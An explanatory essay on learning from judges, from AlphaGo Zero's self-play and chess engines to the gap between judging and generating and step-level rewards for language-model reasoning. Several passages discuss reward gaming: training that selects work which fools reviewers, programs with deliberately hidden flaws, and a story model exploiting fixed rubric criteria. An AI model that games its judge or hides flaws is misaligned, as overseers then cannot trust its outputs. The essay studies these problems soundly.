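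During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using one network to propose moves and another to score the resulting positions. The network that imitated humans worked better for proposing moves than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on a single best one. The scoring network, however, worked better when it was trained on the stronger player's games. AlphaGo therefore got its ideas for moves from people and its judgment from self-play. Proponents of human approval have the reverse in mind, with people judging what the machine proposes.

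AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. That match included the famous Move 37.

### AlphaGo Zero: the player as its own judge

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave it the rules and a single network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

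1. The network proposes moves for the current position and scores the position.
2. A search looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time it follows a line of moves into the future, preferring moves that have scored well so far or that the network thinks likely, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. At the end of the line the network scores the new position, and the search adds this score to the average of every move on the way there.
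3. The search turns the number of visits to each move into a probability π, and the program picks its move accordingly.
4. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
5. Training changes the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The new network then plays the next games.

Training minimises (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term concerns the final result, and the second provides a signal for each move.

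Suppose the network gives a move a probability of only 5%, but the positions after it turn out well, so the search spends 800 of its 1,600 visits on it. Then π for that move is 50%, and training raises the network's 5% towards 50%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a higher probability for this move and can look further beyond it. The program can therefore discover a move like C in the earlier example, which is good only with the right follow-up. The program also replaces a quarter of each move's starting probability with random noise, so that the search is more likely to try moves the network considers unlikely.

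The judge in this loop is the search, which is much stronger than the network it trains, even at the end of training. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, had 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. Each improvement in the network also improves the search. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as becoming its own teacher.

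Other kinds of search can play the same role. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) prove in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* that, for one family of search methods, looking several moves ahead produces a better policy than the old one at each of those moves. The proof assumes exact action values and a perfect model of what each move leads to. Go programs get the perfect model from the rules, but they have to estimate the values.

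### Human-trained and self-trained networks compared

To find out what self-play added, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design on human games from a Go server. Both networks played using search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

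A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25 in the second row. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves. The self-trained network had never seen a human game, but it was better at judging who was winning the professionals' games, and it beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

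The experiment compares self-play with imitation, and nobody scored moves for either network. A network trained on a professional's scores for many possible moves might have done better than one trained only on the moves people chose.

A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. The ratings below are from the same tournament.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
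|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used almost the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but began by imitating human games and kept some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Starting from human games may have held it back a little, though AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training could also explain the difference. Either way, AlphaGo Master far surpassed the people it had first imitated once its training signal no longer came from them.

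AlphaZero applied the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. After nine hours of training, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. In several games it sacrificed pieces for an advantage that came much later. Scoring that looked only a few moves ahead would have penalised those sacrifices, but the loop could learn them because v predicts the final result of the game.

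### Chess from a fixed superhuman judge

In all these programs the judge changed during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried a fixed judge that was already superhuman. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move, which produced 15.3 billion action values. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. The network played without looking ahead, by choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

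The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. The scores it learned from reflected Stockfish's lookahead, so it could play well without looking ahead itself. But when its top five moves all looked certain to win, it tended to switch between winning plans, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among those moves.

The network can be compared with the version of Stockfish that supplied its scores only if both play the same opponents. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. By the usual Elo formula, a 412-point gap means Stockfish would take about 91% of the points in games between them. The network's Lichess rating against other programs only was also 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why it was rated higher against humans: humans resign lost games that a program would play on, ratings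 from the two groups of players are hard to compare, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

Stockfish had already scored every legal move, so the network had no overlooked moves to find. Even if it had learned the scores perfectly, it would only have matched Stockfish, and because it learned them imperfectly, it remained weaker. Ruoss and colleagues say the method is unlikely to outperform its teacher by much.

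Networks learned more from scores than from examples of good moves. A smaller network solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when trained on action values, but 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's best move. Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of data. Scoring every legal move gives about 29 training examples per position instead of one, and the difference largely disappeared when Ruoss and colleagues gave both methods the same number of examples. Step-wise scores are still useful in practice when positions are hard to obtain.

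Networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, played better than Ruoss's network even when neither used search. The best of them reached 2418 in the same tournament. They learned from self-play, but they also saw earlier positions from the game and had a design made for chess, so the source of the scores doesn't explain the whole gap. Newer work on chess without search still uses a superhuman teacher. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), for instance, used Stockfish 17.

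### What this implies for a human judge

TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero both had a judge that improved along with the player, and exact final results to correct it. The results matter more than their small share of the training signal suggests. If a network gave every position a 50% chance of winning, successive estimates would always agree, and temporal-difference learning would have nothing to correct until somebody won. Even with real results, a program that only plays itself can go wrong. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, such a program may settle into a narrow range of positions and a terrible strategy that looks consistent within that range.

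A judge seems to be limited less by being made by humans than by staying fixed. When the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, it scored positions with rules that strong players and programmers had written by hand. No person could have beaten the champion by applying those rules only to the current position. Deep Blue applied them to huge numbers of positions many moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 scores positions with a network that learned from an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. Search improved the scores those heuristics gave, and the network learned the improved scores. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The ratings also depend on how well each program searches, but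 an engine whose scores derive partly from human rules is clearly not stuck at human level.

All of this requires a program that can compute exactly what position follows from each move. Without one, search can't improve a human judge's scores in the same way. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, argued that a player built from human evaluations would contain no more knowledge than its programmers have, even if those evaluations were translated into code perfectly. As a claim about playing strength, that is too strong, given Deep Blue and the policy improvement theorem. Galperin's other worry holds up better. Playing positions out to the end improves on a set of scores only if the scores don't systematically leave out an important strategy.

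The record in games therefore doesn't show how strong a program could become by learning from a fixed human judge. The closest case is the backgammon networks of 1987, which stayed well below the top level. But they were tiny by modern standards and learned from one expert's scores. None of these projects had a panel of champions score millions of moves that a program proposed.

Human judges can also improve with a program's help. For 30 years, backgammon experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 nearly always "slotted", which means moving a single checker to a valuable point where the opponent may well hit it. A 1992 article by Robertie included an analysis in which TD-Gammon had played out the alternatives over thousands of simulated games, and moving one of the rearmost checkers came out ahead. A few top players tried this in tournaments and did well. Tesauro reported that by 1995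 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

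## Is judging a step easier than inventing one?

Backgammon experts gave up slotting within about three years of seeing a better move. They recognised that it was better from the results of simulated games and tournaments, not just by looking at it. People have such cases in mind when they say that judging is easier than inventing. Someone who scores a step in advance has no such results, so it is unclear how much easier judging is then.

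The evaluation–generation gap, also called the generation–verification gap, is the difference between how well someone judges solutions and how well they produce them. It is very large for some tasks and negative for others.

### Why judging looks easier

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible.

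Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has a precise version of the idea that judging is easier than inventing. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One problem in NP is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

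Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, starts from P ≠ NP in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and argues that judging is often easier than inventing in ordinary life too. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare two phones without being able to build one. Employers have to judge an employee's work in much less time than the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

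Leike's figures from academic publishing come closer to research steps. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Review committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the top-rated papers. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would already agree 62.5% of the time, and at 77% agreement, each committee rejects 46% of the papers the other accepts. Reviewers clearly do better than chance, but they miss a lot, even with the advantage of reading a finished paper with its results.

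Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, makes the broadest claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. His examples include theoretical computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new concept without being able to come up with it, physics, where it is far easier to see that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to invent the theory, and computer chips, which a buyer can test. For physics and chips, the judge can rely on experiments. Leike calls it an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer may read a program but not run it.

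People judge research proposals without such feedback, because a proposal has no results yet. Lindner told Filan about recognising great proposals that Lindner would not have thought of, but didn't say how often the proposals that looked great turned out to be great.

### Turning a judge into an inventor

Anyone who can recognise a good step can produce one by looking at candidates until a good one turns up. If a fraction p of the candidates are good, this takes 1/p tries on average. With p = 1%, the average is 100 tries, and 300 are enough 95% of the time. If proposing a candidate takes g units of work and judging it takes c, finding a good step takes about (g + c)/p units on average.

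Inventing can be much harder than judging only if good candidates are rare among those that come to mind. If half of a student's proposals are good, two tries are enough on average. In Cook's factoring problem, a random guess at a 1,000-digit prime factor is right less than once in 10⁹⁹⁶ tries, so even a perfect judge would not make guessing practical. A judge helps a learner most between these extremes, where good steps are rare but do turn up in training. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, describe this condition as coverage, meaning that selection can improve a model only if the model already gives correct solutions a non-negligible probability.

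Judging single steps makes the condition much easier to meet. Suppose a solution needs ten good steps in a row, and one in ten candidates for each step is good. On average, someone who can judge only complete solutions needs 10¹⁰ tries, while someone who can judge each step needs ten tries per step, or 100 in all. With 96 candidates per step, as in the step-reward runs by Uesato and colleagues, there is at least one good candidate 95% of the time even if only 3% of candidates are good.

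All this assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge approves 95% of good steps but also 5% of bad ones. The share of approved steps that are really good is

p × 0.95 / (p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.05)

| Good candidates | Candidates per good one | Approved steps that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 10% | 10 | 68% |
| 1% | 100 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |

The same judge looks excellent in the first row and nearly useless in the last. For at least half of the approved steps to be good, the fraction of bad steps the judge approves must be no larger than the fraction of all steps that are good, so the judge must be more careful when good steps are rarer. Errors also build up along a solution. If one bad step ruins it, a ten-step solution whose steps each have a 68% chance of being good will be good only 2% of the time. That is low, but still 200 million times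 the one in 10¹⁰ chance of guessing every step correctly.

### Why inventing can be easier

If P ≠ NP, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. This doesn't imply that judging is easy in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For research proposals, the dispute is about whether checking is easy.

Judging can also be harder than inventing, as the halting problem shows. It takes one line to write a program that eventually stops running, but no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. Cook's example can also be reversed. Multiplying two large primes produces a number with exactly two large prime factors, but to confirm that someone else's number has this property, you would probably have to factor it.

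In all these cases, many answers are right and the producer can choose a convenient one. Anyone can name a mushroom that is safe to eat by picking one sold in supermarkets. But to judge whether the mushrooms in a stranger's basket are safe, you need to be able to tell edible species from poisonous ones, even when they look alike. When there is only one right answer, judging can't be harder than producing it, because the judge can always solve the problem and compare.

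Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, compares producing and recognising strings in formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by grammatical rules. Producing some valid string is trivial, since one only has to apply the rules. Recognising whether a given string is valid ranges from easy to impossible, depending on the type of grammar. But producing a string that must also meet further conditions, such as expressing a particular meaning, can be as hard as recognition or harder. Peyrichou concludes that the input determines how hard recognition is, while the difficulty of production depends on the task. Training usually does impose further conditions. A research idea, for example, has to be new and important as well as valid, which removes most of the producer's freedom to choose something easy.

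One can also reply to the halting example that a judge who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one or a proof. The judge then has to recognise only some good answers and can reject everything else. One-step training on approval works much like this, since it rewards steps that the judge understands. But the judge also rejects good steps that are hard to understand, and these may include the ones that would have made the system superhuman.

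Sending things back works only if the judge notices that something is unclear. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that people often don't notice. Wentworth claims that a close look at most objects in an ordinary house would reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and were worth paying to avoid. The owner bought the objects anyway because the flaws weren't obvious, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. For example, an office chair that feels comfortable in the shop may give its owner a sore neck a year later. On this view, much of expertise is knowing what to look for, and a judge who lacks that knowledge can't make up for it by looking harder.

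Christiano's side can answer that the chair is still a good chair, and that its owner, who could not have built it, gains a great deal from being able to choose it. A judge who checks only the obvious properties still gets the obvious benefits. Both descriptions seem right, and what they imply for training depends on which properties matter. Rewards from such a judge will improve a learner only on the properties the judge can see.

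A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another essay by Leike, objected that selecting work that looks good to a reviewer also selects work that fools the reviewer. People who make chairs or write papers do this to some extent, but a training run does it systematically, over thousands of attempts. Leike partly agrees, writing that evaluation may be much harder when someone has constructed the input to deceive. If a program has a deliberately hidden flaw, the reviewer might do better to rewrite the program from scratch. But if somebody else points to the flaw, checking it is easy. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike uses this to argue for giving judges AI assistants that report possible bugs.

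### Valid steps and promising steps

Most examples for and against the claim that judging is easier than inventing concern finished products, such as phones, papers and programs. A single step is smaller, which makes it easier to judge in one way and harder in another.

A judge can check that a step is valid using only the step and what came before it. Anyone who has followed a calculation as far as 24 can see that "24 − 3 = 21" is right. Short steps leave little room for hidden flaws, and in formal mathematics an exact checker can do all the checking. The arguments that judging is easier than inventing mostly hold for validity, except when steps are large or obscure, like a thousand lines of new code.

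To check that a step is promising, the judge has to forecast what will follow, so P and NP are a poor guide here. You can check a Sudoku solution from the finished grid alone. To prove that a chess move wins, you need more than the move itself. You need an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply to that, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

In chess, the 1/p argument also puts an upper limit on the gap between judging and inventing. The positions used by Ruoss and colleagues had about 29 legal moves on average, so a judge who could score any move correctly could find the best one with about 29 judgments. A superb judge of chess moves can therefore also play well, given the time and patience to consider every move.

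Research has no list of legal moves. The number of possible experiments is practically unlimited, most are pointless, and a given researcher may have a good idea once in several years. If researchers can forecast which proposals will work, the gap between judging and inventing could therefore be much larger than in chess, which makes Lindner's experience with students plausible. Unlike a chess move, a proposal also comes with arguments. Once a student has explained why an experiment would settle a question, the supervisor doesn't need to repeat the search that led to it.

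Even a judge who waits for the results may not learn which steps were good. The discussion of Wentworth's post gives the example of a product built by 100 workers that works only if all of them do their part correctly. If the product fails, none of the workers can tell from the failure whether their own part was at fault, and finding out would be a large project in itself. A judge who wants to learn from experience which research steps lead to good results has the same difficulty.

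### What experiments with language models have found

Developers often have a model judge its own answers, so there are now many measurements of the gap between judging and inventing in models. In an early one from OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model to summarise some aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the flaw described in the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game. Because each model learned all the tasks together, a difference between tasks could not come from one model knowing more than another.

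Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Larger models could also use their critiques to write better summaries, which small models could not. But the researchers found no clear sign that critiques caught up with yes-or-no verdicts as models grew, and they concluded that even large models may notice flaws that they don't put into words. A human who relies on a model's explanation of why a step is bad may therefore miss flaws that the model noticed.

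*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. The model answers each question 128 times and judges every answer. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 70% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points. The paper also uses a relative gap, which divides the gap by the share of all answers that are wrong. In this example, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

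By this definition, a model can have a positive gap without being better at judging than at answering. For example, a model might answer correctly 90% of the time but judge correctly only 65% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep 585 right ones and 35 wrong ones, so 94% of the kept answers would be right. The model only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Training therefore doesn't require judging to be easier than inventing, at least for a modest gain.

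Some models didn't meet even this condition. On two sets of mathematics problems, small or early models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging, although they solved a fair number of problems. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With some methods of judging, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. The absolute gap showed no such trend, presumably because better models have less room for improvement.

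The type of task also mattered. Most models could not improve by judging themselves on tasks that involved looking up facts, or that required more reasoning or planning than they were capable of. The result for facts makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't confirm it either. The result for reasoning and planning is a concern for hard research, where judging a step may take as much reasoning as finding it.

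Song and colleagues also let one model judge another's answers. The gap grew with the ability of the judge and shrank with the ability of the model that gave the answers. Training seems to narrow the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the answers it had approved, the gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the model's size, and the model's answers became less varied. Feng and colleagues saw a smaller drop. They had three small models answer in turn, with the last one seeing all the earlier answers, and used its answer as the reference for training. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and the gap shrank by 26 to 40%.

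### Facts and stories

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied where the gap comes from by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. After each round of training, they asked the models what cures the disease and whether a named substance cures it. All the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. The gap opened early in training and usually closed as the model learned the fact properly. It reopened when training moved on to other facts, because the models lost the ability to state the old facts faster than the ability to confirm them.

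The same pattern appeared in leading models from OpenAI and Google. They were more likely to recognise than to recall facts with moderate coverage on the web, such as older basketball scores. They could do neither for facts with very little coverage, such as old winning lottery numbers. For this kind of task, then, the gap between recognising and recalling is a sign of partial knowledge and disappears when knowledge is complete.

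Models were also less discriminating when judging answers than when producing them. Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training had included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A judge with this weakness would keep rewarding steps that rely on outdated results.

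Creative writing is a harder test because it has no answer key. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had a small model write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs, and pick the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, judged the chosen stories to be better on average than a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

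They then trained the smaller model on such comparisons, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The trained model therefore wrote better than its judge, which was better at choosing between stories than at writing them. This is a low standard, though, because the stories were compared with a small model's and not with human authors'.

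The result also depended on how the judge evaluated the stories. In an earlier method, the judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose throughout training, but the stories stopped getting better after a few hundred steps. Motwani and colleagues instead introduced one criterion at a time, adding a new one every 100 steps and giving it half the weight. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The judge was good enough for training only when the model had no time to exploit any one criterion. On one test, the model trained with the new method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, against 57.5% for the earlier method.

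### When models judge badly

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, compared models with people on producing text and images and on understanding them. The models often produced better work than people did, yet were worse than people at choosing the right option or answering questions about what they had produced. People usually have to understand something before they can make it, but models learn to produce directly from examples, so the human experience that judging is easier than inventing may not apply to them.

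Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, show how much a judge can depend on already having the answer. They had the large model DeepSeek-V3 grade another model's solutions to hard mathematics problems. Its verdicts agreed with the truth at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When it could compare each solution with the correct answer, agreement rose to 0.98, and a model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 with the same help. In research, a judge has no known answer to compare against.

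They also found that tests of recognition can overstate a judge's ability. They trained a small model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without showing it the questions. It got 83% on a test with two options per question, and 41% on one with ten. Wrong options often look wrong for superficial reasons, so someone who picks the right solution from a list may have recognised only that the others were badly made. Recognising badly made solutions doesn't help once a learner has stopped making obvious mistakes.

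Many developers now ask models to write the criteria for other models' work, such as test programs or grading rubrics, which requires deciding in advance what separates right from wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with judging one candidate at a time. Models received a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged single words or listed all the words that fit. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every wrong inclusion and every omission. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

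When Chen and colleagues asked the same models to write the rule as a short program, the score was about 0.99. The models could state the rule but couldn't list what it allowed in one go. Letting a model reason first removed the difference almost entirely, from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1.

The difficulty remained when there was no simple rule to restate. Models that judged single programs fairly well (an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote tests that accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs, because the tests checked for things the task did not require. If such tests supply the rewards, training penalizes most correct solutions, including any that the model writing the tests did not foresee. Having a judge assess each step as it comes is slower, but on this evidence it is more likely to accept unforeseen correct solutions.

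### Can experts tell which research ideas will work?

No judge in these experiments had to forecast anything. The most direct evidence on forecasts comes from two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University. For the first, published in 2024, they recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language models. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated those ideas and an AI system's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts', and perhaps slightly less feasible.

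In the second study, from 2025, 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first. Each was randomly assigned an idea from either the AI or a human, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. On several of these measures, the human ideas now scored higher.

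These reviewers were in nearly the same position as someone who approves research steps in training, because they knew the field and judged proposals without seeing results. They overrated the kind of idea a machine produces more than the other kind. Overrating every idea equally would not have harmed a learner, but one trained on the first set of ratings would have moved towards ideas that look exciting as proposals and then give disappointing results.

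The studies suggest that recognising a good proposal is harder than it feels to reviewers, who don't find out whether they misjudged the ideas they liked less because in ordinary academic life nobody carries those ideas out. This doesn't make expert forecasts worthless. Forty-three projects is a small sample, and a score can fall because the person who carried out the idea did it badly. The AI system was also from 2024 and had no training on expert ratings. The studies didn't test the kind of judge Lindner has in mind, who spends real effort on each verdict and sees the work again after the next hour.

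Replacing the experts with a model doesn't solve the problem yet. Language models that act as judges tend to rate their own output above other work of the same quality. A model with this bias is a poor judge for a learner that writes the way it does, because it gives high scores to what the learner already produces, so the learner changes little.

### When the gap exists

For a single step, the judge's advantage depends mostly on whether the evidence is already available. It is large when the judge can check the step right away, as with a line of algebra, a reported bug or a program that the judge can run. It is smaller when the evidence will only come later. The judge then needs either good reasons from the proposer or experience with similar steps that had clear results. Weather forecasters get such results every day, while a scientist who approves ten projects a year gets very few, because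 she learns how only some of them went, and only years later.

The designer can move a step from one group to the other by changing its length. If the step is only a proposal for an experiment, the judge can only predict how the experiment will turn out. If the step is an hour's work on the experiment, it may include a small first result, which gives the judge some evidence for predicting the rest. Longer steps make it easier to judge whether a step is promising, but harder to check that everything in it is valid.

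How much a judge helps depends as much on the candidate steps as on the judge. A learner that always proposes the same step gives the judge nothing to choose between, so even a perfect judge can't help it. Good steps have to be rare enough for the judge's help to be worth having, but not so rare that most of the steps the judge approves are bad. The judge also has to be right about the steps the learner actually proposes, which change during training. A supervisor who can easily tell a first-year student's good ideas from the bad ones may find this much harder once the student has become the better scientist.

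## Do step rewards beat final-answer rewards in language models?

Step scores have helped language models most when used to choose among finished solutions. Training on the scores has brought smaller gains and has sometimes made models much worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers, where researchers can reward one model for right answers and another for good steps, then compare how many new problems each solves.

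### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and it got 23.5% of new problems wrong. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, and it got 22.3% wrong. The two versions differed more in their reasoning, since annotators found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the first version's correctly answered problems and 11.4% of the second's.

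Two later runs are a closer test because, unlike imitation, they involve a judge. Their reward came from a scoring model, trained on final answers in one run and on human labels of the steps in the other. The model trained with the answer-based scorer got 12.7% of problems wrong, and the one trained with the step-based scorer got 12.9% wrong. Mistaken reasoning fell to 3.4% and 3.8% respectively, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

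The answer-trained scorer had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on, which surprised Uesato and colleagues. A plausible reason is that a network given half a solution to a school problem can spot a wrong line more easily than it can work out the answer. But the experiment was unlikely to show much advantage from human step labels, because the step-trained scorer started as a copy of the answer-trained one and was trained on step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

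Lightman and colleagues used far more labels, harder competition problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. Their generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a scoring model picked one. The step-trained scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities, and chose the solution with the highest product. It chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, more than an answer-trained scorer or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for the vote.

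The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models all trained on the same solutions. The large step-trained scorer supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one.

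Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator on these scores. Training is a harder test for a scorer than selecting among finished solutions, because training shifts the generator towards whatever scores well, including steps that the scorer overrates. In selection, the solutions have not been shaped to suit the scorer, but the scorer can only choose from what the generator already writes.

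### Three ways to score steps without human labels

The 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues collected were too expensive for most developers. A widely used substitute comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024):

1. Cut a solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model complete it several times, say eight.
3. Compare the final answers with the answer key. The soft score is the share of completions that are right, and the hard score is 1 if at least one is right.
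4. Train a process reward model to predict these scores, so that new steps need no sampling.

If a model completes a solution eight times from the line "4 × 6 = 24" and seven of the completions end in the correct answer, 21, the line's soft score is 7/8, or 0.875. This score estimates the line's action value, which here is the probability of reaching the correct answer when that model writes the rest of the solution. Tesauro and Galperin scored backgammon moves in the same way, by playing games to the end.

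Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard scores with human labels. The scores matched the labels on only 61 to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the completions. Sometimes the model repaired a wrong step later and still reached the right answer, and sometimes it made a mistake after a correct step. Xie and colleagues had a language model discard successful completions that had repaired the step, which raised agreement for one of the completing models from 61% to 71%. These disagreements are errors if the score is meant to measure whether a step is correct, but if it is meant to measure how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from that step, a wrong step that the solver reliably repairs deserves a high score.

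A cheaper approach extracts step scores from a model that has seen only whole solutions and whether their answers were right. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), known as PRIME, starts with two copies of a language model and keeps one fixed as a reference. Training changes the other copy so that it gives correct solutions a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong solutions a lower one. Each token then gets the score

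β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference)

where β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so these scores add up to the score of the whole solution. If the trained copy gives the line "4 × 6 = 24" a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.4, the line scores β log 2, or about 0.69β. If "4 × 6 = 25" drops from 0.2 to 0.05, it scores about −1.39β. PRIME keeps updating the trained copy on the policy's latest solutions, which requires only their final answers.

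The related method *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer to predict after every step whether the final answer will be right, and labels a step as the first error if the prediction drops sharply after it, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, instead divide the final reward among the steps. They train a model to predict success from all the steps together, then credit each step with its share of the difference between that prediction and the prediction for a blank solution.

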